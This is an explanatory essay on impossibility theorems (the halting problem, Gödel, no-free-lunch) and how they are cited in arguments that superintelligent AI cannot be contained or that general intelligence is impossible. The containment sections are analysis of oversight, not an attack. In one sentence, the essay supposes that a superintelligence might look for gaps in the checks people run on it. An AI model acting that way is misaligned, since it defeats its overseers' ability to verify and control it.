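# Impossibility theorems in arguments about advanced AI: what they prove and what they do not

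## What is an impossibility theorem, and how can it be cited beyond its scope?

An impossibility theorem is a proof that nothing of a precisely defined kind can meet a precisely defined requirement. An old example is the proof that no fraction multiplied by itself equals 2. Since the 1930s, logicians and computer scientists have proved such theorems about computation, proof and learning. Writers on artificial intelligence now cite three families of them as showing that some feat of advanced AI is impossible. The no-free-lunch theorems, which concern learning averaged over all possible problems, are used to argue against general intelligence. Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which concern what a system of axioms cannot prove, are used to argue against machine minds. The halting problem and Rice's theorem, which concern what one program can determine about others, are used to argue that nobody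 could contain or verify a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human. The theorems are not in dispute, but people disagree about what follows from them.

One example is the preprint *The Impossibility of AI Containment* (Haider, 2024), which claims that Gödel's theorem, the halting problem and other theories "collectively prove the impossibility of AI containment". It sets out to prove that people cannot have "complete control" of an AI system, which would mean fully predicting its actions and ensuring that it keeps to its safety requirements in every possible scenario. That is much more demanding than what most readers will take containment to mean, which is keeping the system from harming the outside world. Even without full prediction, some guarantees are possible. The programmers of a strong chess engine cannot foresee its moves (if they could, they would play as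 well as it does), but they can be sure that it will never move a bishop like a knight. Haider also grants that containment in practice will probably mean accepting a small error rate, and recommends spending on risk management instead of on absolute control, which makes sense only if something short of complete control is worth having.

### The halting problem

The undecidability of the halting problem has the shortest proof of all the theorems in this debate. The proof needs a model of a computer, and the standard one is the Turing machine, which has an endless tape of cells and a finite table of rules. At each step the machine reads the symbol in one cell, and the rules determine which symbol it writes there, which way it moves, which state it enters next, and whether it stops. A Turing machine can compute anything that a laptop or a data centre can. Since a program is itself a string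 of symbols, one program can take another as its input, as compilers and virus scanners do.

A yes-or-no question about infinitely many cases is decidable if a single procedure always finishes and gives the right answer, and undecidable if no such procedure exists. "Is this whole number prime?" is decidable because one can try every smaller divisor. The halting problem is the question whether a given program, started on a given input, ever stops. If the program stops when run, the answer is yes. But a program still running after a million years might stop tomorrow, so waiting alone cannot show that it never will. Hamkins and Nenu (2024) point out in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* that an observer can also spot a program that has fallen into an exact repeating loop. The hard cases are therefore programs that run forever without repeating themselves, such as a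 search through larger and larger numbers for one that does not exist.

Suppose there is a procedure H that, given any program and any input, always finishes and correctly reports whether the program halts on that input. We can then use H to build a new program, q, which takes the text of a program p as input and runs H to check whether p halts on its own text. If H reports that p halts, q loops forever; if H reports that p runs forever, q stops. When q is run on its own text, it therefore halts if H reports that it runs forever, and runs forever if H reports that it halts. H is wrong in both cases, so no such H exists.

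Textbooks usually credit this to Alan Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu point out that the paper contains neither the halting problem nor the argument above. Turing designed his machines to run forever, printing the digits of a number, and one of the questions he proved undecidable was whether a machine ever prints a given symbol. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument about halting in 1952, and the name "halting problem" comes from Martin Davis.

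For each proposed checker that always answers, the proof constructs one program that the checker gets wrong. Others can still get that program right, since the opposite of whatever H reports about q is true. One could patch H to handle this exception, but the same proof would then construct a program that the patched checker gets wrong. For any single program and input, either a procedure that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the correct answer, so the proof rules out only a procedure that is right in every case.

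*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) shows how far case-by-case work can go. It establishes the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with five states and two symbols can run, starting from a blank tape, before it halts. In 1990 the mathematician Allen Brady had predicted that nobody would ever prove the answer. The proof had to settle whether each such machine halts, which meant 181,385,789 machines after an enumeration method removed the redundant ones. The collaborators wrote a series of partial checkers, each of which worked for some large family of machines. Thirteen machines got past all the checkers and needed individual proofs; one of these runs for more than 10<sup>51</sup> steps before it settles into a loop. The answer is 47,176,870 steps, and a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs mechanically, has confirmed it.

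The same work also suggests where such efforts may stall. One machine with 25 states halts exactly if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in number theory since 1742, is false. Another, with 748 states, halts exactly if a standard system of axioms for set theory contradicts itself. By one of Gödel's theorems, if those axioms are consistent, they cannot prove that this machine runs forever. So a particular set of tools can be unable to settle a single case, but showing this requires a separate argument about that case, because it does not follow from undecidability alone.

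### Reductions

Mathematicians usually show that a new question is undecidable by using a reduction, rather than by building a new self-referential program. A reduction is a recipe that turns every case of a question known to be undecidable into a case of the new one. For example, Turing asked whether a program ever prints a given symbol. Any program can be rewritten to print a symbol it uses nowhere else just before it halts, and otherwise to behave exactly as before. On any input, the rewritten program prints that symbol if and only if the original halts. A reliable checker for printing could therefore be used to build a reliable checker for halting, which cannot exist.

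To prove the new question undecidable, the recipe has to convert the halting question for every program into a question about printing. The reverse conversion would show only that printing is no harder than halting.

Replacing "prints the special symbol" with "does something harmful" gives the core of the best-known argument that nobody can contain a superintelligence. But the reduction proves undecidability only for a class of systems wide enough to include a disguised version of every possible program. Mathematics cannot settle whether the AI systems that people build, or would agree to build, form such a class.

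### The bridge premise

Nearly all arguments from impossibility theorems to claims about AI have three parts: a theorem, a bridge premise and a conclusion. The bridge premise is the assumption, outside the theorem, that real AI systems and goals are of the kind the theorem describes. The argument from the halting problem runs roughly as follows. The theorem is that no procedure decides, for every program, whether it halts. The bridge premise is that to keep a superintelligence under control, people would have to decide questions of that kind about programs of any complexity. The conclusion is that nobody can keep a superintelligence under control. Mathematicians have proved only the theorem, so the conclusion depends on the bridge premise, which tends to get much less space.

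Some arguments have hardly any bridge premise linking the theorem to AI. Haider considers the command "Disobey this order", which a machine cannot obey without disobeying it, and likens such commands to Gödel's unprovable statements. Haider infers from this that explicit control over AI is structurally flawed. But the defect is in the command, which nobody could carry out, and a soldier who received it would still be under the army's control. The comparison is also weak, because Gödel's statements involve no contradiction. They are statements that a given system of axioms can neither prove nor refute. *The Verification Gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites Rice's theorem and Gödel's, among others, for the claim that "absolute control and universal verification" of the safety of general-purpose AI are impossible. The part about verification is fairly close to Rice's theorem as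 long as it includes the word "universal". Readers who repeat the claim without that word have added a bridge premise, probably without noticing.

Physicists have also cited an impossibility proof beyond its scope. In 1932, John von Neumann claimed to have proved that no "hidden variables", unobserved properties beneath the quantum description, could complete quantum mechanics. Dardashti (2021) recounts the response in *No-Go Theorems*. Grete Hermann objected within a few years that von Neumann had assumed what he set out to prove, but others still called the proof decisive into the 1960s. John Bell then wrote that von Neumann's proof "does not justify his informal conclusion", though a philosopher was still defending it in 2010.

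Dardashti's more instructive case is a 1967 theorem by Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula. They proved, under five stated conditions, that the symmetries of space and time combine with the internal symmetries of particles only in a trivial way, and most physicists gave up looking for a nontrivial combination. Within a few years, three groups working for unrelated reasons found one, now called supersymmetry. Coleman and Mandula's proof was correct, but they had assumed, without listing it as a condition, that symmetries take a particular mathematical form (a Lie algebra). The three groups used a more general form.

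### Five ways the bridge fails

In arguments about AI the trouble is usually one of five misreadings.

- "No method for all cases" becomes "no method for this case". No key opens every lock, but most people can open their own front door.
- Unlimited machines become real ones. Nobody can finish counting the whole numbers; anybody can count the coins in a jar.
- An average over all conceivable worlds becomes a statement about ours, as often happens with the no-free-lunch theorems. If lost keys were equally likely to be anywhere in the universe, no plan of search would beat another, yet people sensibly start with their coat pockets.
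- "Not perfectly" becomes "not adequately". No umbrella stops every drop.
- "No guarantee" becomes "it will fail". Nobody can guarantee that a given house will not burn down this year, and nearly all of them are still standing in December.

The most common mistake in citing the halting problem is to conclude that a particular case can't be decided because no procedure can decide every case. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER) addressed this mistake in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), a reply to the best-known paper on containment. The response draws a comparison with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof.

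The halting theorem in its strict form does not apply to real computers, because their memory is finite, but whether a program halts may still be impractical to calculate. A computer with a fixed amount of memory has a limited number of configurations. If it runs without outside input, it must either halt or return to an earlier configuration and repeat forever, so somebody who watched for long enough would always get the answer. But the number of configurations doubles with every extra bit of memory, and for any ordinary computer "long enough" far exceeds the age of the universe.

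Whether an imperfect method is adequate depends on what it is used for. Moshe Vardi, then editor-in-chief of Communications of the ACM, discussed this in a 2011 editorial prompted by a tool that had found subtle termination errors in Microsoft's software. He wrote that most real programs that terminate do so for rather simple reasons, because programmers almost never think of deep ones. In his view, engineering provides confidence rather than mathematical guarantees. His explanation is about code that people write, so applying it to the behaviour of a trained neural network would require a new argument.

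More recent evidence fits his view of ordinary code. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) gave language models 2,328 programs from an international software verification competition and asked whether each one terminates on all inputs. Under the competition's rules, a correct "terminates" earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 32. The researchers took ten answers per program and counted any disagreement as "unknown". On that basis GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, would have placed second and third, behind one specialist tool. Their proofs were much worse than their verdicts. When GPT-5 correctly judged that a program could run forever, its required description of the endless run passed an independent check only about 41% of the time. This performance could be very useful to a programmer hunting for bugs, but not to somebody for whom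 a single wrong answer would be a catastrophe. In that case "not perfectly" may amount to "not adequately", but the reason is the high stakes, not a theorem about halting.

The fifth misreading can also be made in reverse. A program can be safe even if nobody can prove it, so the lack of a guarantee is not evidence of danger. Refuting an impossibility argument does not make a program safe either. CSER rejects the claim that the consequences of running a program are unpredictable in principle, but adds that complex programs can still have unintended consequences, which it regards as a great potential source of risk.

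### The "proves too much" test

A reader can quickly catch a bad bridge from a theorem to a claim about AI without knowing any of the mathematics. The test keeps the argument's form but replaces "superintelligence" with human minds or ordinary software. If the new conclusion is plainly false, something is wrong with the original argument. In the eleventh century, Anselm argued that God, as the greatest conceivable being, must exist, and Gaunilo answered that the same reasoning would prove the existence of a perfect island. The name "proving too much" causes some confusion. Alexander (2013) clarified in the comments below his blog post *Proving Too Much* that the fallacy is having an argument that proves too much, and the technique is pointing this out.

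CSER applies the test to the containment argument. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is perfectly predictable, although the argument seems to show that all programs are unpredictable. The argument would also make humans unpredictable in principle, since a person with pencil, paper and enough patience can carry out any program by hand, yet what people do mostly follows some logic.

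The result of the test depends on which conclusion the arguer has drawn. "No procedure can check every possible program for safety" is just as true when the programs are word processors, so this modest claim passes. "Nobody can ever know that this program is safe" is false of many small programs, so the argument for it fails. A defender can reply that a superintelligence differs from a word processor in some way that matters, perhaps because it would look for gaps in whatever checks people run on it. That may well be right, but the argument then depends on that difference, which needs evidence of its own.

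The test also has a limit: it can show that something is wrong with an argument without showing what. Mizrahi's *On Proving Too Much* distinguishes three things the charge can mean: the argument is valid but has a false premise, its premises are true but its form is invalid, or its premises give the conclusion some support without settling it. The perfect island example doesn't show which of these is wrong with Anselm's proof, so philosophers who agreed that the proof fails could still disagree about why. In the arguments about AI, the fault is a little easier to locate because the theorems are sound, which makes the bridge premise the likely source of the error. Identifying which of the five misreadings is involved, if any, still requires comparing the exact statement of the theorem with the claim about AI.

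## What do the no-free-lunch theorems prove?

"No free lunch" is the name of several theorems about learning and search, and people arguing about AI often mix up three of them. David Wolpert's 1996 theorem is about learning from examples. A related theorem, found in textbooks, is about learners that have too little data. A 1997 theorem by Wolpert and William Macready is about searching for the best of many options. The three rest on different assumptions, but one small example can illustrate them all.

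A function on three points in a row gives each point the value 0 or 1, so it can be written as three digits. For example, 011 has a 0 at the first point and a 1 at the other two. There are eight such functions, and in four of them the values never decrease from left to right.

| Function | Values never decrease? | 1 at the first point? | 1 at the last point? | Last value same as middle value? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
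| 000 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 001 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 011 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 111 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 010 | no | no | no | no |
| 100 | no | yes | no | yes |
| 101 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 110 | no | yes | no | no |

### Wolpert's theorem on learning

In supervised learning, a program uses correctly labeled inputs to learn how to label new ones. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) compares such programs by their errors on inputs that were not in the training data.

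Suppose a learner has seen the values at the first and middle points and must predict the last one. Whatever those values are, two functions fit them, one with a 0 at the last point and one with a 1, so any prediction is right for one function and wrong for the other. The rules "copy the middle value", "give the opposite of the middle value" and "always answer 0" are therefore each right for four of the eight functions.

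In general, let X be a finite set of inputs, and let the target f give each input its correct label, 0 or 1. A learner A takes a sample S of labelled inputs and returns a classifier, which is a rule for labelling every input. Write err(A, S, f) for the share of inputs outside S that this classifier gets wrong. If all targets are equally likely, then for every learner A, and for every choice of training inputs that leaves at least one out,

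average over all f of err(A, S, f) = 1/2.

The reason is the same as with three points. For any unseen input, half of the targets that fit the sample give 0 and half give 1. Wolpert's version also allows partly random labels.

The theorem depends on how the learner is scored as well as on the equal weights. Here each prediction is either right or wrong. Wolpert noted that some other scores, such as squared error, produce differences between learners. If the penalty is the square of the distance from the truth, predicting 1/2 for the last point always gives a penalty of 1/4, while predicting 0 or 1 gives an average penalty of 1/2, so a learner that hedges does better.

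The score also excludes inputs the learner has already seen. If it included all three inputs, a learner that remembered the two known values and guessed the third would get 5/6 of them right on average, while one that gave the opposite of each known value would get only 1/6 right. Baxter (1999) objected that the theorem applies only when training and test data never overlap, a case he thought had limited relevance to machine learning.

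The objection is correct about the three points, but it matters much less when there are many possible inputs. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a bound for inputs made of 40 yes-or-no features, with all combinations equally likely. With fewer than a million training examples, including the inputs already seen in training changes the expected error by less than about one in a million. The learner will almost never see the same input twice, so memory alone won't help it.

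### The textbook theorem on too little data

The 2019 blog post *Don't cite the No Free Lunch Theorem* says that people often cite Wolpert's 1996 paper without having read it, usually to support the claim that no single model can be the best at everything. A theorem in Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David's textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* is closer to that claim. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) gives the textbook theorem's proof in a form that a computer can check.

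Fix any learner A and any sample size n that is at most half the number of possible inputs. Let D be a probability distribution over labelled inputs, and let L<sub>D</sub> be the probability of a wrong label on a fresh input from D, whether or not the learner has seen that input before. Then there is a distribution D and a classifier f* such that

L<sub>D</sub>(f*) = 0, but the average of L<sub>D</sub>(A(S)) over samples S of size n is at least 1/4.

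In other words, the learner fails at a task for which a perfect predictor exists. The proof takes 2n inputs and makes them equally likely. A sample of size n misses at least half of them, and on each input it misses, the learner is wrong under half of all possible labellings. Its error averaged over the labellings is therefore at least 1/4. At least one labelling must give an error as high as the average, and D is the distribution in which the 2n inputs are equally likely and have those labels.

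A learner that sees one of three points at random and predicts that the other two have the same value makes no errors on 000. On 001 it gets an average of 4/9 of the points wrong, while a program that always answers 001 gets none wrong.

Unlike Wolpert's theorem, which is about an average, the textbook theorem says that a bad case exists. Its proof averages over all labellings only as an intermediate step, so accepting the conclusion doesn't require believing that they are equally likely. But the conclusion is weaker, because it doesn't rule out that some learners fail much less often than others, or that the bad case never comes up in practice. D is also chosen after the learner and sample size, so the same learner might do well on D with more data.

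### The search theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, considered a different task. An engineer who wants the cheapest of a million designs can test them one at a time, and has to decide which to test next. The designs form a finite set X, and an unknown function f gives each one a cost from a finite set Y. A search algorithm chooses the next untested point using only the points and values found so far. After m tests, the algorithm gets a score Φ that depends only on the values it has found, such as the lowest cost so far. For any two algorithms a and b, any m and any such score,

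sum over all f of Φ(f, m, a) = sum over all f of Φ(f, m, b).

Suppose there are three points and a search has two looks to find a 1. A search that never repeats a point fails only if both looks find a 0. The third point can then have either value, so the search fails for two functions and succeeds for six, whichever points it chose. A search that looked at the same point twice would succeed for only four, so Wolpert and Macready count only distinct tests. They also leave computing time out of the score, so an algorithm that needs a second per step can get the same score as one that needs a year per step.

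The tie disappears when some functions are ruled out. Suppose that the values never decrease and that there is time for only one look. Looking at the last point finds a 1 in three of the four remaining functions, while looking at the first point finds a 1 in only one. Among the four functions ruled out, these figures are reversed. In general, an algorithm that beats another on one set of functions loses by the same total on all the rest, but that loss doesn't matter to a searcher who will never meet the rest.

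### When the search theorem holds

Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved in 2001 that if each function in a set is equally likely, all non-repeating search algorithms perform equally on average, for every score, if and only if the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if shuffling the values of any function in it among the points always gives another function in the set. The set of four never-decreasing functions is not closed, because shuffling 001 can give 010.

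Closure stops a searcher from learning where to look. As *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) explains, even a searcher who knew how many untested points had each value would find every arrangement of those values equally likely. For example, if exactly one of the three points has a 1, a searcher who finds a 0 at the first point learns that the 1 is elsewhere but has no reason to prefer the middle point to the last.

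Closed sets are easy to count. Shuffling never changes the number of 1s, so the eight functions fall into four groups: one function with no 1s, three with one, three with two, and one with three. A closed set has to contain all of a group or none of it, which gives 2<sup>4</sup> − 1 = 15 non-empty closed sets out of 2<sup>8</sup> − 1 = 255. Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, derived the general formula. For |X| points and |Y| values there are

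2<sup>C</sup> − 1 non-empty closed sets, where C is the number of ways to choose |X| things from |X| + |Y| − 1.

With eight points instead of three, and still only two values, there are 511 closed sets out of about 10<sup>77</sup>.

These numbers imply that a real problem probably escapes the theorem only if we treat every set of functions as equally likely, which is the same kind of assumption that critics dislike in the theorem itself. Igel and Toussaint see this gap and ask whether the rare closed sets might be the important ones. Their better argument is that in many real problems some options are neighbours, and the values of neighbours cannot differ by the full range. On an elevation map, for example, a summit is not next to a square at sea level, but shuffling the squares could put the two side by side. A set of functions that excludes such jumps is therefore not closed.

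Even then, if the condition fails, it follows only that some algorithms differ on some score, not which algorithm is better or by how much. If a single function were removed from a closed set of a billion, the theorem would no longer hold exactly, but the differences between algorithms would be tiny.

The functions need not all be equally likely either. The search theorem needs only that functions which are rearrangements of one another have the same probability, as Igel and Toussaint showed in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. Suppose each of the three points independently has a 10% chance of being a 1. Every non-repeating search then has the same 19% chance of finding a 1 within two looks. But a learner that always predicts 0 will be right 90% of the time, compared with 10% for one that always predicts 1. All searches can therefore be equally good even when some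 predictions are much better than others, so we can't simply apply the search theorem to learning.

### Wolpert's later account

In the 1990s Wolpert summed up his results by writing that all algorithms are equivalent on average, and many readers took him to be describing the real world. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, denies that the theorems advocate a uniform distribution over problems. He calls it a tool for proving other things. What he considers fundamental is a formula for how well an algorithm does when problem f has probability P(f):

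expected performance = sum over all f of P(f) × (the algorithm's result on f).

An algorithm's average score depends on its result on each function f and on P(f), the probability that f comes up in the world. An algorithm does well if it gets its good results on the functions that are likely to come up, which Wolpert calls being aligned with P(f). In the example, looking first at any given point has the result 1 for four functions and 0 for the other four. If each function has probability 1/8, every choice of first point therefore scores 1/2 on average. If the four never-decreasing functions have probability 1/4 each, looking first at the last point scores 3/4 on average, and looking first at the first point scores 1/4.

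So, he argues, we cannot justify a particular algorithm just by pointing out that the real world is not uniform. If the values never increased, the first point would be the better place to look. If we knew only that the values either never increased or never decreased, with both equally likely, we would have no reason to prefer any first look. But this knowledge can still help if we have two looks. Checking both ends would find a 1 three times in four, while checking the first and middle points would find one five times in eight.

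Wolpert's favourite illustration is cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning methods. It holds back part of the data, trains each method on the rest, and picks the method that does best on the part held back. Anti-cross-validation picks the one that does worst. By the 1996 theorem, the two are equally good on unseen inputs, averaged over all targets. Wolpert finds it hard to imagine a scientist choosing anti-cross-validation, and admits that cases where it wins are difficult to construct. He concludes that scientists share an assumption about the world that nobody has managed to state formally. He treats a preference for functions with short descriptions as another assumption about P(f).

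Algorithms with equal averages may also differ in a way that matters. Wolpert and Macready point out that one algorithm could beat another by a wide margin on a few problems and lose only narrowly on many. A cautious person might well prefer the first algorithm because it never loses badly. Wolpert speculates that a difference of this kind could eventually justify cross-validation, but he has no proof.

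### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that Wolpert's equivalence claim concedes too much to the sceptic. If every labelling of the unseen inputs is equally likely, no amount of data carries information about those labels, so all learners are equal only because there is nothing to learn. In 1996 Wolpert put the burden of proof on anyone who claimed that the true distribution favoured their algorithm. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he should first justify the uniform distribution, or even the assumption that learning problems are drawn from an objective distribution at all.

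He answers part of this in his later account, which no longer requires anybody to believe in the uniform distribution. But he still holds that, without an assumption about P(f), there is no formal reason to prefer cross-validation, and they do disagree about that.

Their own proposal starts from what a learning algorithm takes as input. The theorems treat it as a function of the data alone. Any such function must have an inductive bias, meaning that it prefers some explanations of the data to others that fit equally well, and it will do badly where that bias is wrong. Many standard methods, however, take a second input, which is a model chosen by the user. Empirical risk minimization, for example, takes a sample and a set F of candidate classifiers, and picks the candidate with the fewest errors on the sample. If F is finite and the n examples are independent draws from one distribution,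 then whatever that distribution is,

expected error of the chosen classifier ≤ error of the best classifier in F + √(log |F| / 2n).

With a thousand candidates and ten thousand examples, the last term is about 0.019, so the method comes within two percentage points of the best available candidate. The opposite method, which picks the candidate with the most errors on the sample, comes equally close to the worst. Sterkenburg and Grünwald consider it absurd to call the two methods equally justified.

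This guarantee is compatible with Wolpert's theorem. Under the uniform distribution, with enough data and few repeated inputs, the best and the worst candidates in F are both expected to be wrong about half the time. Empirical risk minimization still finds nearly the best candidate, but that candidate is no better than tossing a coin. The guarantee is useful only if F contains a good classifier, which the mathematics cannot ensure. Someone who has reason to think F contains one also has reason to use the method.

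The user must still justify the choice of F, usually by appealing to past experience, and that appeal needs justifying too. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this. It is David Hume's problem of why the past should be any guide to the future, and they think the theorems neither solve it nor make it worse.

They also admit that their account fits deep learning less well. A large neural network can represent almost any function, so the set F excludes very little and expresses hardly any assumption. The bias seems to come largely from the training procedure, which tends to find simple solutions among the many that fit the data. Wolpert's theorem still implies that a trained network must have some inductive bias, but nobody chose that bias explicitly, and it is much harder to describe.

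## Do the no-free-lunch theorems rule out general intelligence?

François Chollet, an AI researcher, used the theorems to argue against general intelligence in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. In an intelligence explosion, an AI would improve its own design, and each improved version would do the same, until the result far exceeded any human. Chollet thought this was impossible partly because "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence". He said we know this for a fact because, by the no-free-lunch theorem, no problem-solving algorithm can beat random chance across all possible problems. He concluded that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky quoted the passage and answered it in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which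 he co-founded.

The bridge premise is that an intelligence counts as general only if it does well across all possible problems, with every problem counting equally. Readers can easily miss this premise. One reader, who recommended the essay in a post also called *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, concluded from it that there is no general intelligence and that nobody will ever find a "God's algorithm" for optimisation. The first conclusion follows only if the bridge premise is added. The second is roughly what the theorems imply, if such an algorithm has to be the best one for every conceivable problem.

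Some of Chollet's other arguments don't use the theorem and would have to be answered separately. For example, in a passage that Mind Matters (2018) quoted with approval, he reasoned that one person cannot design an intelligence in a single lifetime, since billions of people have lived and none has done it.

### Hoel's looser principle

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel made a more careful case in *Superintelligence is a free lunch* (2017). He does not rely on the theorem itself, because it covers every possible problem without weighting each by how likely it is. Instead, he proposes a looser "No Free Lunch principle", that getting better at one thing makes you worse at others. He expects this to hold across evolution, learning and engineering.

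Hoel's main analogy is a "superorganism" that is fitter in every environment than whatever lives there now. It would have to tolerate more heat than the bacteria of deep-sea vents, survive harsher conditions than a tardigrade, and hunt better than a pack of orcas. We can define such a creature but nobody could build one, and Hoel thinks the same is true of a superintelligence. He also cites a study in which no game-playing program did well across a whole range of computer games. He adds that even a passable generalist would lose to specialists that had given up some abilities to be better at others.

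Because Hoel sets the theorem aside, his argument lacks the certainty of a proof. He generalises instead from biology and from the software of 2017, and some of that evidence is out of date. In a later note he acknowledges that single AI agents now do very well at multiple tasks, and he expects "human-equivalent" general AI in his lifetime, though still not superintelligence. The analogy with biology also sets a very high standard. Humans gained power over orcas by building ships, without ever becoming better swimmers. And a limit on evolved bodies may not apply to machines. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Hoel and to the writer Kevin Kelly, argues that the trade-offs in human cognition do not limit artificial superintelligences.

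### LeCun and Hassabis

The dispute became public again in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. His example was chess, which people play worse than machines because they cannot hold enough positions in memory.

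Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would mean acting well in every environment a computer could simulate. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in whatever it is learning. But he wrote that, in theory, a general system could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He described human brains and AI foundation models as approximate Turing machines. The two were arguing about the concept of general intelligence, not about any existing model. In January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Hassabis called the systems of the day "nowhere near" human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI).

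The claim that a single learner can learn "anything computable" is too strong. For any program that always gives a prediction for the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, a second program can run the first and print the opposite of each prediction. The resulting sequence is computable, but the first program gets every digit wrong, however much time, memory and data it has. The halting proof uses the same trick. This limit matters little in practice, since few of the sequences that people want to predict were built to defeat one particular predictor.

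LeCun and three co-authors answered Hassabis in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They say that even if brains are approximately Turing machines, people have finite memory, time and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They also argue that the theorem makes an AI that can do "literally anything computable" an infeasible goal. In their restatement of the theorem, a system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each.

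The no-free-lunch theorem holds even for algorithms with unlimited energy, so the energy argument is a separate one. The energy argument also assumes that each task needs its own share of a system's resources. But a program for long multiplication fits on a page and solves infinitely many problems with one procedure. How thinly a general system must spread its resources therefore depends on how much its tasks have in common.

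The paper proposes that the field aim for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which could learn to exceed humans at any task they can do and could also learn useful tasks they cannot. Many people would call that AGI, or even superintelligence. LeCun and his co-authors reject the word "general", but they do not think the theorem prevents machines from overtaking people.

### Everything conceivable and everything humans do

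Wolpert proved that, in a certain sense, no system is good at everything conceivable. This is very different from the claim that no system can exceed humans at everything humans do, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose each input consists of ten yes-or-no features, giving 1,024 possible inputs and about 10<sup>308</sup> ways to label them. Suppose people care about a billion of these labellings, and on every one a machine's predictions are 10 percentage points more accurate than a human's. By Wolpert's theorem, the machine must do worse than the human on the remaining labellings by the same total. If this loss is spread evenly, it comes to less than 10<sup>−298</sup> of a percentage point on each, which is too small for anyone to notice.

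Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet has the same structure. He grants that people would do badly in a universe whose future had no simple relation to its past, but argues that the human brain does much better than other primate brains in a very broad range of environments, including many that natural selection never optimised for. Astronauts could still function on the Moon because it is similar enough to the Earth for past experience to guide them. *What are the no free lunch theorems*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, adds that an AGI needs to perform well only in our universe.

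The argument also proves too much. By Wolpert's average, a human, a lizard and a coin toss are equally good at predicting unseen cases. If that average showed that no machine could be much more capable than a human, it would also show that no human could be much more capable than a lizard. In response to Chollet's essay, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial, since it shows only that nobody can beat brute-force search on random problems, and wrote that citing it for the limits of AI was "not a promising sign".

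### The same argument against evolution

In his 2002 book *No Free Lunch*, William Dembski, a leading advocate of intelligent design, used the search theorem to argue against Darwinian evolution. He treated evolution as a search through DNA sequences for the few that produce complex organisms. Häggström (2005), in *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems*, puts the number of sequences up to the length of the human genome at around 10<sup>1,800,000,000</sup> and agrees with Dembski that picking them at random would almost certainly never find a complex organism. Dembski argued that, by the theorem, no other search, including natural selection, can be expected to do better. If the theorem's assumption about fitness was wrong, he argued, then an intelligent designer must have arranged the fitness of the sequences so that evolution could succeed.

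Häggström, a mathematician, showed that averaging over all fitness functions equally is the same as drawing the fitness of each sequence independently at random. Searching the sequences is then like looking for the ace of spades in a shuffled deck spread face down, where no order of turning over the cards is faster on average than any other. If real fitness were like this, changing one letter of a healthy person's DNA would be as bad as assembling a new genome at random, and "given the human mutation rate, we would all be dead". In reality, similar sequences tend to have similar fitness. Häggström saw no need for a designer to explain this, since similar causes often have similar effects throughout nature.

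He also answered the objection that, when we know nothing about a function, it is fairest to treat every possibility as equally likely. Suppose we tested a thousand pairs of neighbouring sequences from all over the space and found that fitness was almost identical within each pair but varied widely between pairs. Anybody would conclude that neighbours elsewhere are probably similar too. Someone who began with equal weights could not conclude this, so equal weighting is a much stronger assumption than it appears.

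Häggström notes that clustering alone does not guarantee that evolution can reach complex organisms, so biologists need other evidence. Similarly, rejecting equal weights does not show that anyone will build AGI.

### Giving simpler worlds more weight

The best-studied alternative to equal weights gives simpler worlds more weight. It measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. A very short program can print a million 1s, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly needs a program about a million bits long. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff turned this into a prior, an assignment of probabilities made before seeing any data. Roughly, a pattern whose shortest program has k bits gets a weight of 2<sup>−k</sup>, so each extra bit halves the weight.

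Patterns that can be described briefly are rare. Fewer than about one string in a thousand has a description that is even 11 bits shorter than the string itself. Wolpert's uniform average is therefore almost entirely an average over worlds without any pattern. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* that some learner does better than guessing under Solomonoff's prior instead of a uniform one.

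They call this result "extremely weak", and it is. It covers a learner that has already seen all but a fixed number of the inputs, and in the proof the whole advantage comes from the one world in which every label is 1. Their second result is more useful. It is about a learner that always picks the simplest rule that fits its examples. If the examples are a small random share of a large and easily described set of inputs, then approximately

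share of unseen inputs it gets wrong < 2 × (bits needed to describe the true rule) / (number of examples).

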